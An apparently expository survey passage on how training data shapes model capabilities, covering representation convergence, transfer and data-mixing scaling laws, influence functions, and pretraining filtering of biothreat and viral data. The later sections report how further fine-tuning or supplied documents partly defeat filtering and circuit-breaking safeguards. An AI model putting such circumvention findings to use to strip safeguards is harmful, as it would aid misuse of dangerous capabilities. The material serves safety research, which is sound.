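If cups and saucers each appear in 10% of scenes and together in 5%, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 5, or about 1.6. If they were independent, it would be 0. If every scene had exactly one picture and one description, the PMI values would be the same for pictures and text, and image and text models would learn the same similarities. Real captions leave out most of the picture, so the proof doesn't cover them, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge.

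To measure agreement, they took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture $i$, an image model finds the $k$ other pictures with the most similar vectors, and a language model does the same for the captions. The score is the share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

$$s_i = \frac{|N_{\text{image}}(i) \cap N_{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

With $k = 10$ and two neighbours in common, the score is 0.2. Guessing would give an average of about 0.01.

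Better language models agreed more with image models, but the average agreement score reached only 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether that counts as strong agreement. In a comparison of 78 image models, those that did better at a range of visual tasks agreed more with one another.

### How much of the agreement is real?

Some measures of similarity between networks rise with network size even when the networks share no structure. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that wider networks get higher scores by chance, and that deeper ones give researchers more pairs of layers to search for the best match. They corrected for both effects by randomly re-pairing pictures and captions many times and measuring how high the scores rose.

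After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its linear CKA with image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between ability and nearest-neighbour agreement stayed near 0.85. As language models improve, their representations increasingly match those of image models in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are. Gröger and colleagues present this as a refinement of the hypothesis, not a refutation.

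Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) were more critical in *Back into Plato's Cave*. With only 1,024 pictures to choose from, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. When the collection grew to 15 million, agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger collection, the image model might find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

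*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) offers a partial defence, arguing that if $k$ stays at ten while the collection grows, the neighbours have to be much closer, so at least part of the fall comes from a stricter test. Koepke and colleagues had also found stable agreement when they kept $k$ at 1% of the collection. But the fall is hard to dismiss, because in their control, pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. Fine-grained agreement is possible at that scale, but text models and image models don't have it with each other.

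The trend also does not clearly continue. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, and the recent ones agreed with image models less than the 2024 trend predicts from their reasoning scores. The trend partly continued when they measured ability by text prediction or everyday common sense. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to about 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Tjandrasuwita and colleagues, in which agreement depended on how much information the two kinds of data shared.

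Other critics doubt that similarity scores can settle the question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers still don't agree on what the models are supposed to converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that these methods can't distinguish a representation of the world from a chance correlation. More narrowly, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues' local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so scale may not explain why only one of the trends survived.

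Text and image models probably share broad categories, which would explain why Merullo and colleagues' linear map often conveyed the general kind of animal even when the caption named the wrong animal.

The hypothesis predicts that text should help most with data about the same world, and that better language models should help more. Huh and colleagues themselves expect little in common between narrow tasks, such as predicting protein structures and keeping a car in its lane. Transfer from text to image classification fits the prediction. But training a Vision Transformer on brackets, which don't describe any world, gave a gain of similar size. The gains in control are no easier to explain, because a list of random symbols doesn't describe a hopping leg or its surroundings.

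### A small shared region of weight space

The early results on frozen transformers and Wikipedia pretraining prompted a bolder conjecture that well-trained transformers all end up in the same small region of weight space, whatever their task, and that training from scratch mostly consists of getting there. If so, a model pretrained on text would quickly learn a control task such as hopping because pretraining had already moved its weights most of the way to that region.

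Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) ran the closest recent test in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*. They collected more than 1,200 networks, grouped them by architecture, and looked for a few directions in weight space that captured most of the differences within each group. For about 500 Vision Transformers, they found 16 such directions per layer. They then rebuilt five other Vision Transformers using only those directions, and average accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.8%.

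However, most of these networks can't be used to test the conjecture. The 500 Mistral models are LoRA adapters for one base model, and the 50 LLaMA models are fine-tuned versions of another. Networks with the same starting point would stay close together even if no universal region existed. Many of the Vision Transformers may also share a starting point, because they are public models that Kaushik and colleagues did not screen.

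The better evidence comes from nine image classifiers trained from scratch on different datasets. When they were rebuilt from shared directions, their average accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.9%. But all nine are convolutional networks that learned from images. Showing that networks share a set of directions is also a weaker finding than showing that they lie in a small region, because two networks can be far apart along the same direction.

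Other work finds common structure in networks' predictions rather than in their weights. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) reports that networks with very different designs pass through similar sets of predictions as they learn the same task. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes this similarity to the task rather than the network. If that is right, there is no reason to expect a network learning English and one learning a hopping task to follow the same path.

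*Neural Thickets* (2026) supports a more modest version of the conjecture. Small random changes to the weights of a large pretrained model often improve it at some task, but very rarely improve a small model. Trying many random changes and combining the best ones worked about as well as standard reinforcement learning methods. Large-scale pretraining therefore seems to leave a network close to solutions for many tasks. This can't explain the gains in the Wikipedia experiments, because the model there had only 600,000 weights.

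Text-trained weights slowed training on ListOps, and pretraining on brackets, which worked so well for recall, made small transformers worse at reversed addition. Such harm should be rare if one region of weight space were good for every task.

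## Can capabilities be forecast from the mix of training data?

No known theory predicts which data will help with which task, so forecasts have to rely on curves fitted to past training runs. These curves usually predict a model's loss on familiar kinds of text to within a few per cent. They predict the model's capabilities much less reliably, and are least reliable for skills that the training data rarely shows directly.

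### Measuring transfer in characters of Python

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, expressed transfer as an amount of data. They pretrained transformers on English text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and compared them with models of the same size that had trained only on Python. If the text-trained model reaches some loss after one million characters of Python and the other model needs five million, the text was worth four million characters. They called this number the effective data transferred, $D_T$, and found that it followed a power law:

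$$D_T = k \, D_F^{\alpha} \, N^{\beta}$$

$D_F$ is the number of characters used for fine-tuning, and $N$ is the number of weights outside the embeddings. For text to Python, $k$ is 19,000, $\alpha$ is 0.18 and $\beta$ is 0.38.

For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, $D_F^{0.18}$ is about 9.7 and $N^{0.38}$ is about 774. By the formula, pretraining on text was therefore worth 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or roughly 142 million, characters of Python, about 475 times what the model received. Hernandez and colleagues read a figure of about 1,000 times off the training curves for the same case, so the formula can be wrong by a factor of two even on the data used to fit it.

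Replacing half the pretraining text with code in other programming languages changed $k$ to 210,000 and $\alpha$ to 0.096. In the same example, this pretraining would be worth about 546 million characters, nearly four times as much as with text alone.

The formula works only when Python is scarce. When Python was plentiful, small models pretrained on text did worse than models trained from scratch, an effect Hernandez and colleagues called ossification. They barely tuned the learning rate for fine-tuning, so better settings might have reduced this harm.

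Web text contains some code, so the text-trained models may have already seen Python. The larger ones performed as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to about 0.3% of the text. To test whether Python already in the text fully explained this, Hernandez and colleagues added that much Python to it. If it did, the effective amount of Python should have doubled, but it grew 4.5-fold. They concluded that most of the benefit came from the natural language in the text.

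The result shows that training on text makes each Python example more useful, but not that a model can learn Python without examples. The added Python had the effect of about 3.5 times as much Python. At that rate, hidden Python making up less than 0.1% of the text could have produced the original effect.

### Why the formula can't cover an unmeasured pair

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that $\alpha$ measures how close two kinds of data are, with a smaller value meaning closer. But they can find $\alpha$ only by fine-tuning on the target data, so the formula can't be used to calculate it in advance for pairs such as English and joint angles, or chemistry papers and a laboratory skill. They measured only one target, Python, and say it is unclear whether other pairs would follow a power law.

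*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) proposes a different formula, fitted with a model of 2.8 billion weights:

$$L = (A \, p^{-\alpha} + G) \, f^{-\beta} + E$$

Here $p$ is the amount of pretraining, $f$ is the amount of fine-tuning data, and $E$ is the loss that no model could avoid. The new term, $G$, is the transfer gap. As $p$ grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks to zero but $G$ remains, so a large $G$ means that more pretraining on this source will never help much. Knowing $G$ for a dangerous skill would be very useful, but it also has to be measured separately for each pair.

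### Predicting loss from the mixture

Developers usually train a model on a mix of sources, and a data-mixing law predicts the model's loss from each source's share of the mix. To find the law, researchers train many small models on different mixtures and fit a formula to their losses. They then use the formula to predict the loss for mixtures they have not tried.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixing Laws*, fitted the loss on source $i$ with an exponential:

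$$L_i = c_i + k_i \exp\Big(\sum_j t_{ij} \, r_j\Big)$$

Here $r_j$ is the share of source $j$, and the other parameters are fitted. The more negative $t_{ij}$ is, the more source $j$ helps with source $i$ compared with the other sources. The fitted $t_{ij}$ values therefore form a kind of transfer table.

Ye and colleagues fitted the formula to 24 mixtures of code, books and web pages, then tested it on eight others. The average error was 0.037 on code and less than 0.008 on books and web pages. Guessing the midpoint of the observed range would have given errors of 0.88 on code, 0.13 on books and 0.10 on web pages. They then combined the formula with ordinary scaling laws to choose a mixture for a model with a billion weights. That model did about as well as one trained for 48% more steps on the default mixture.

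Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, put mixture, model size and training length into one formula:

$$L = E + \frac{1}{\sum_i C_i h_i^{\gamma_i}} + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

In the formula, $h_i$ is the share of source $i$ in the training mix, $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. It was fitted on models with up to 1.4 billion weights and used to predict the losses of models with three and seven billion. The average error ranged from 0.31% on C4, a collection of web pages, to 4.45% on Wikipedia. A more flexible version halved the error on Wikipedia but doubled it on GitHub. Between 10 and 20 mixtures were enough for a good fit.

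Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, compared their own law with four earlier methods on 64 models with a billion weights each. The models had trained on different mixtures of 17 sources, and the errors below are for mixtures left out of the fitting:

| Method | Relative error (%) | Absolute error | Fitted numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and Zheng | 1.53 | 0.034 | 85 |
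| Shukor and colleagues | 2.21 | 0.052 | 595 |
| BiMix | 2.96 | 0.144 | 34 |
| RegMix | 6.48 | 0.136 | 289 |
| Ye and colleagues | 6.99 | 0.059 | 323 |

The new law had the lowest relative and absolute error, with far fewer fitted parameters than most of the others. The ranking of the rest depends on the measure, since the exponential law comes last by relative error but third by absolute error. RegMix trains a general-purpose regression model on the results of small runs instead of assuming a formula, an approach that the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) calls implicit.

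Mixing laws that fit well have not always led to good mixtures. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Aioli* that existing mixing methods gave inconsistent results because they set the parameters of their laws inaccurately. Repeating scarce sources, as developers often do, causes another problem. In experiments in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), a law that ignored which source each token came from failed completely at predicting the best mixture.

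### Missing sources and sudden thresholds

Mixing laws are weakest where safety researchers would most like a forecast, which is for skills whose own data is rare or absent. Dai and Zheng's formula contains the term $A_i (D h_i)^{-a_i}$, which becomes infinite when the share $h_i$ is zero, so they left such cases out of the fit. Shukor and colleagues kept every share above about a tenth. Ye and colleagues included mixtures that lacked a source entirely, and their exponential formula stays finite when a share is zero. But they still needed other runs that trained on that source, and text from it to measure the loss.

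Dai and Zheng also assume that sources share common skills, such as grammar and basic arithmetic, while each rare skill belongs to only one source. They argue that this is a useful approximation, and on simulated data the law stayed accurate when up to 40% of the rare skills were shared. But because the law assumes that rare skills don't transfer between sources, it can't be used to predict which ones will.

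Learning can also start abruptly as a topic's share of the training data rises. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text and tested how many of the facts models learned. A model with 410 million weights learned almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% of the data, and about 80% of them at 40%. Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. At a 20% share, a model with 70 million weights still scored close to zero after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

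Their explanation is that a model uses its limited capacity for whatever reduces the loss most. Below some critical share of the training data, learning a biography reduces the loss less than learning more about ordinary web text, so the model doesn't learn the biographies. A larger model has already learned more of the web text and has capacity left over. Gu and colleagues found that the critical share follows a power law in model size, so in principle a developer could predict it. But small models below the threshold would all score near zero, so their scores wouldn't show what a larger model will learn.

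These thresholds are very high because the small models in the experiment had to memorise hundreds of thousands of unrelated people. A skill that takes little capacity could have a far lower threshold.

Poor tuning can hide trends in small models too. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights. They saw no scaling law when they tried four training configurations per size, and needed 256 to fit one accurately. In the smallest models, 7.9% of random configurations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million weights. A forecast built from a few small runs may therefore reflect the runs' learning rates more than their training data.

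### From loss to capability

A developer who can predict a model's loss still has to work out what the model will be able to do. This is hard partly because small, steady improvements can produce sudden jumps in a benchmark score. Suppose an answer takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right with probability $p$. The chance that the whole answer is correct is $p^{20}$, which is 1% when $p$ is 0.8, 12% when it is 0.9 and 82% when it is 0.99. Scoring each step separately would show a gradual trend, but Lourie and colleagues point out that choosing the measure carefully removes only some of the irregularity.

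*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that scores improved predictably on only 18 of 46 tasks as models got better at predicting text. On the others, scores fell, rose before falling, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to fit, or showed no trend.

Pretraining loss is even harder to convert into a forecast of task performance when the data mix changes. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found that the relation between pretraining loss and loss on later tasks depends mainly on the pretraining data. Model size, tokenizer and even large changes of architecture mattered little. Lourie and colleagues rely on this result when they treat models with equal perplexity as equally capable, but only for models trained on the same data. A forecast from the data mix has to compare models trained on different data, for which equal perplexity no longer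 implies equal capability.

Models with the same loss can have different skills, as the experiments with logical derivations and with stacks and queues showed. Shukor and colleagues found a related mismatch between loss and skill in models with seven billion weights. The model trained on the mixture chosen to minimise average loss on the training sources scored 32% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The model trained on a mixture chosen to minimise loss on OpenHermes, a small set of high-quality instructions, scored 37%. The two models tied on several other benchmarks.

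*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence. Models of different sizes, trained with different ways of stretching a limited dataset, all fell on one curve relating validation loss to benchmark performance. But stretching a dataset changes its content much less than adding or removing a subject does. The models also performed so close to chance on school mathematics and programming that the researchers measured how well they predicted the correct answer rather than whether they could produce it.

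Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, built the most complete route from mixture to benchmark score. They first predict losses from the mixture and the model size, then convert losses into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{accuracy} = C + \frac{A}{1 + \exp(k_1 L_1 + \dots + k_n L_n + B)}$$

Here $L_1$ to $L_n$ are the losses on different validation sets, and an accurate fit required more than 200 sets. The curve worked well on 14 benchmarks. The mixture law was fitted on models with up to seven billion total weights, then used to choose a mixture for a model with 55 billion, which uses only 1.2 billion for each token. Benchmark performance improved by up to 3% over earlier methods, and the search took half as much compute.

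This is progress for developers who want better scores on known tests. It doesn't extend easily to a new skill, because fitting the curve requires models that already score above chance. And the large-scale test checked whether the chosen mixture was good, which is easier than predicting a particular score.

Elicitation adds more uncertainty. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models with similar pretraining budgets can differ widely after further training. A forecast therefore has to specify how people will prompt or fine-tune the model, and for how long.

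Forecasting capabilities from a list of what the data contains can also lead to overestimates, because a model can learn every fact a task requires and still be unable to do the task. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models had 97% accuracy on questions about single facts but only 1% on questions that required combining two facts. Adding examples of such combinations to pretraining raised accuracy on the combined questions to 54% for the people those examples covered, but left it at 1% for a held-out group.

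### Tracing an answer back to documents

Data attribution works backward from a trained model's answer to the training documents that led to it. The exact method is to remove one document, retrain the model and measure how the answer's probability changes. Retraining the model for each of millions of documents is infeasible, so researchers estimate the change with influence functions.

The estimate starts from the document. Its gradient shows how the weights should change to predict the document better. A second gradient shows how changes in the weights would affect the log-probability of the answer, $f$. If giving the document more weight in training would push the model towards the answer, the influence is positive:

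$$\text{influence} = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L_{\text{doc}}$$

$H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. Where the loss rises steeply as the weights change, one document can't move them far, because doing so would raise the loss on the rest of the data. Suppose a model has a single weight, the curvature is 2, the document's gradient is −0.4 and the answer's gradient is 0.5. The influence is then −0.5 × ½ × (−0.4), or 0.1, so counting the document slightly more in training makes the answer slightly more likely.

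For a model with billions of weights, $H$ is far too large to compute. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used an approximation that treats layers as independent and covers only the feedforward layers. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope between two points and simple equations. The researchers then ranked five million pretraining documents by their influence on each answer.

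At least one document stating the answer was among the 500 most influential for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. For reasoning questions, this happened only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one, although a search of the five million documents found many answers to intermediate steps.

The documents that influenced the models' reasoning tended to show how to do the calculation. On the slope questions, code or formulas for calculating a slope appeared among the top 100 documents for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. Documents that helped with one slope question usually helped with the others, even though the numbers differed. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models learn procedures from such documents and apply them to new numbers.

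If that is right, someone screening a dataset for a skill should look for explanations of the method as well as worked answers. But the study gives little support for transfer between distant subjects. A document's influence on slope questions mostly did not correlate with its influence on other kinds of reasoning, and a page of code for calculating slopes is still direct data about slopes.

The five million documents contain 2.5 billion tokens, a small sample of the models' pretraining data, so a few rare but highly influential documents could be missing. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely because the documents they found were so relevant. The method also ignores fine-tuning and treats attention layers as fixed, although the lookups that transferred best in the experiments with procedural data depended on attention. The researchers checked their estimates on a fine-tuning set but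 not on pretraining data. Removing influential documents from the fine-tuning set and retraining hurt accuracy more than removing random ones.

Gu and colleagues later tested the slope skill by changing the pretraining data. In a collection of mathematical web pages, they replaced every document containing the word "slope" with clean worked examples. As with the biographies, models learned to calculate slopes only once the share of this data or the size of the model passed a threshold. Relevant documents can therefore have no visible effect on a skill if there are too few of them or the model is too small.

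Influence functions also need a trained model and an answer to explain, so they aren't enough for a forecast on their own. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) defines the harder task of predicting unintended behaviour, such as bias or unsafe answers, from a fine-tuning set before any fine-tuning. It reports that neither human annotators nor frontier models could reliably spot the relevant signals by reading the data.

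### Forecasts made before training

A fair test of capability forecasting must start before the training run. Researchers would publish the data mix, count the documents that show each target skill directly, and choose skills with few or no such documents. Forecasters would then register a predicted score and range for each skill, along with the prompts, number of attempts and fine-tuning that the test will allow. Some skills should be ones that nobody expects to transfer, since otherwise a person who always predicts success would look accurate. After training models of several sizes with several seeds, the researchers would compare the forecasts' accuracy with that of a simple rule, such as assuming no transfer.

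*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) uses a method close to what this question needs, a blind test registered in advance, but it predicts when a skill will appear during training, not whether a given data mix will produce it. The skill it studies is copying from earlier in a sequence. In seven public series of models, attention heads that attend to the previous token appeared before the model could copy, as expected from how induction heads work. The appearance of these heads is therefore a usable warning, but for a skill whose mechanism researchers already understand. The study also shows how easily a registered test can go wrong. One unusual late result broke its original definition of when the skill had appeared, so the definition had to change.

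Language models can forecast some training outcomes. In an example from *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), Claude Opus 5 was given the first 20% of a training run and the settings of the model being trained, and it predicted the rest of the loss curve with an average error of 0.045. Assuming that the loss would stay at its last value gave an error of 1.24. Claude had no readable description of the data mix, and it predicted loss rather than capabilities.

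*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports the closest experiment on scarce data. Its largest model has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, when there were no programming languages. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on such text a few Python functions as examples, then asked them to write new ones. The team counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked.

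The models solved a few problems, and performance improved slowly with model size, but all of them were far behind models of the same design trained on modern web pages. Every correct program was a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, a model received a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus.

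The 13-billion-weight model had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, so some later documents had got into the training data, and a few of those could have contained code. The prompts also included Python examples, so the test measured learning from context as much as transfer from old text. Levine and colleagues report no forecasts made before the tests, so we cannot tell whether people who knew the training data would have predicted these scores.

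## Does removing dangerous text remove the dangerous capability?

A small language model learns much less about a dangerous subject when text about it is removed from the training data, usually with little harm to the model's other abilities. But the model can still use dangerous information it is given later, and filtering is unlikely to remove skills that it can also learn from harmless material. Most of the language models in these experiments have fewer than seven billion weights, and much larger ones may be better at working out the missing information.

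Data filtering is the most direct test of whether a model's training data determines what it can do. Researchers train one model on everything and another on everything except one subject, then compare the two. If a skill can come from unrelated data, the filtered model should still have some of it. Levine and colleagues' models were trained only on text from before 1931, which excluded every newer subject, whereas a safety filter is meant to remove only one.

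### Filtering out biological threats

In the most thorough public experiment, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, mostly from web pages. They trained versions with and without documents related to biological threats.

The full filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. More than 90% of documents contain too few of these terms to be flagged, so they go straight into the training set. A small classifier then checks the flagged documents and removes those it classifies as hazardous. This second stage is useful because a word like "pathogen" also appears in a lot of harmless text. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

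For most of training, O'Brien and colleagues filtered with only the blocklist, dropping every document it flagged, about 8% of the total. In a shorter final phase on higher-quality text, they again used only the blocklist for one model but added the classifier for another. They repeated a little of the remaining text for the filtered models so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

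O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about facts that are related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, while guessing gets 25%, so they removed the questions that other language models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

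On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering also lowered scores on the multiple-choice version, but by less than circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of a dangerous subject. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

This is good evidence that a model learns specialised facts mainly from text that contains them. It is weaker evidence about practical skill, because WMDP-Bio doesn't test whether a model can plan an experiment or notice why one has failed.

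### Further training and supplied documents

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards the developer added after pretraining. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of related scientific text, more than ten times as much as the alternatives did.

That is still only about 0.05% of the text the models originally trained on. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the amount is small in absolute terms and that someone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing power. Building the WMDP questions and accompanying documents cost more than $200,000, and those cover only a fairly harmless substitute for the real subject.

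Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not improve the filtered models' scores on hazardous knowledge, but the same training quickly undid circuit breaking. Circuit breaking seems to have left the knowledge in place but made it hard to access, while the filtered models apparently had little of it to recover.

The filter gave almost no protection when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions and supplied each with the abstract of a scientific paper that contained the answer. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well. Circuit breaking reduced performance on these questions, but no combination of defences protected against someone who both trained the model further and gave it documents.

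This was expected because the filter was designed to leave reading comprehension intact. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could also read it without a model's help. That is reassuring for a small model that does little more than locate the answer, but less so for a strong model that can explain the document, combine it with others and help with the next step.

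### A smaller effect at Anthropic

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report a more modest result from Anthropic. They scored every pretraining document for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed those that scored above a threshold, and trained a new model on the rest.

Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction because the model's lead over guessing, which would score 25%, fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The unfiltered model was already close to chance, so there was little for a filter to remove, and it is hard to say how the method would work on a stronger model. Scores on general knowledge, science, mathematics, code and prose did not drop significantly.

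The remaining lead could come from hazardous documents that the classifier missed, from ordinary chemistry and biology text, or from answers that are easy to guess. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and only learning from the ordinary chemistry and biology text would be transfer from harmless text.

A classifier's accuracy on labelled examples is a poor guide to what a model will know after its training data has been filtered. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents was a large language model following written instructions. When Chen and colleagues added it as a second step after a smaller classifier, the filtered model's hazard score rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents.

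### Filtering single tokens

A page about greenhouse farming might contain one sentence on food poisoning. A document filter must keep or discard the whole page. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead marked individual tokens. In one version, the model reads the marked tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. In another, a placeholder also replaces them, so the model never sees them.

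Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. After training with the placeholders, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation.

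Measuring text prediction may exaggerate the effect, because the method works by stopping the model from learning to predict the very tokens being tested. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested the largest models on medical exams. Models trained with either kind of filtering scored close to chance on two of the exams. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no effect on scores in subjects less related to medicine.

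Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models, over a range from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. This suggests that bigger models in this range don't make up for missing text by transferring skills from other subjects. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, since a very capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that slip through. When they flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate already made filtering much less effective.

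One objection to filtering is that a model has to understand a dangerous subject in order to recognise and refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more harmless questions. The document-filtered model refused both kinds at similar rates. A model may be able to refuse questions just by telling unfamiliar subjects from familiar ones, but that wouldn't let a developer permit one branch of medicine and forbid another. The filtered models were poor at distinguishing between branches of medicine.

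### The viruses missing from Evo 2

Developers of biological models filter genetic sequences instead of prose. Evo 2, a model that predicts the next letter of DNA, trained on 9.3 trillion letters from all domains of life. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain that they left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, animals, plants and fungi) but kept those that infect bacteria.

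The Evo 2 researchers' own checks suggested that the exclusion worked. The model predicted the sequences of the excluded viruses poorly. Its scores for mutations in human virus proteins did not correlate with how well the mutated proteins functioned, though its scores for bacterial and human proteins did. When the researchers tried to make it produce human virus proteins, the results were essentially random.

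These checks have no matched baseline, because Brixi and colleagues did not train a version of Evo 2 on data that included the viruses. Some of the weakness might have been there even if the viruses had been included.

The exclusion held only partly in later tests. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) trained Evo 2 further and recovered some of its ability to make predictions about viruses, though it still performed much worse than a specialised tool. They concluded that leaving out data is unlikely to be a fully robust safeguard for open models.

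*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes another set of tests that examine the model's internal vectors as well as its outputs. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* summarises the finding by saying that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers despite filtering. If so, the model must have learned it from sequences that the filter missed or from sequences from other organisms, and learning it from other organisms would be transfer. A developer who checks only the model's outputs could miss this knowledge.

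Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* reports that Evo 2 has also contributed to the design of new viruses that infect bacteria. Brixi and colleagues had kept such viruses in the training data, so this doesn't show that the exclusion failed. It does mean that the model had learned something general about how viral genomes work, and nobody knows how much of that would carry over to the viruses they excluded.

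### How much viral skill comes from other proteins?

For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained a series of protein models, with eight million to three billion weights, on a large database with and without its viral proteins. This comparison is missing for Evo 2.

One test asked the models to rank mutations by how much they harm a protein. The score is the correlation between the model's ranking and laboratory measurements. The table shows how much the score rose between the smallest and the largest model:

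| Proteins tested | Trained on all proteins | Trained without viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 |

Without any viral proteins in its training data, the model still got 36% of the improvement on viral ones, but most of it required viral data. The 36% figure is an unusually direct measurement of transfer, though the uncertainty is wide (13 to 60%). Some transfer is unsurprising because viral and non-viral proteins consist of the same amino acids and obey the same physics.

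The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size, as it had for Rathi and Radford. Both kinds of model improved, but the unfiltered ones improved faster. A filter may therefore delay a capability rather than prevent it, since a large enough filtered model could do as well as a smaller unfiltered one that people already considered risky.

Maiwald and colleagues also tried removing only some groups of viruses from the training data. Performance fell mainly on the removed families and hardly changed on the others, so training on some viral families did little to make up for leaving out others.

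Further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. The computing cost rose with model size but was less than $80 even for the largest model. Further training on data that the filter had allowed also restored some of the lost performance.

Each model was trained only once, and a single virus family, the retroviruses, accounted for most of the effect. The tests also measure how well a model predicts proteins, which is very different from the ability to cause harm.

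### Inference from scattered hints

A filter can remove every document that states a fact and still leave enough clues for a model to work it out. In one experiment in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on the distances between known cities and an unnamed one, identified only by a code. No document said that the city was Paris, but the model could say so when asked afterwards, without seeing any of the distances in the prompt or writing out its reasoning.

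In other experiments, models trained only on the results of single coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased, and models trained on input-output pairs could write out the function. A filter that judges each document separately would let all of this material through, because no single distance or coin flip reveals the underlying fact.

The results were unreliable, especially with smaller models and more complicated patterns, even though the conditions were favourable. The fine-tuning data consisted of many consistent hints about one hidden fact, whereas hints in ordinary pretraining data are scattered among billions of unrelated documents. The model had also already learned a lot about Paris, so it only had to connect a new label to a familiar place. Reconstructing a laboratory procedure that appears nowhere in the training data would be much harder.

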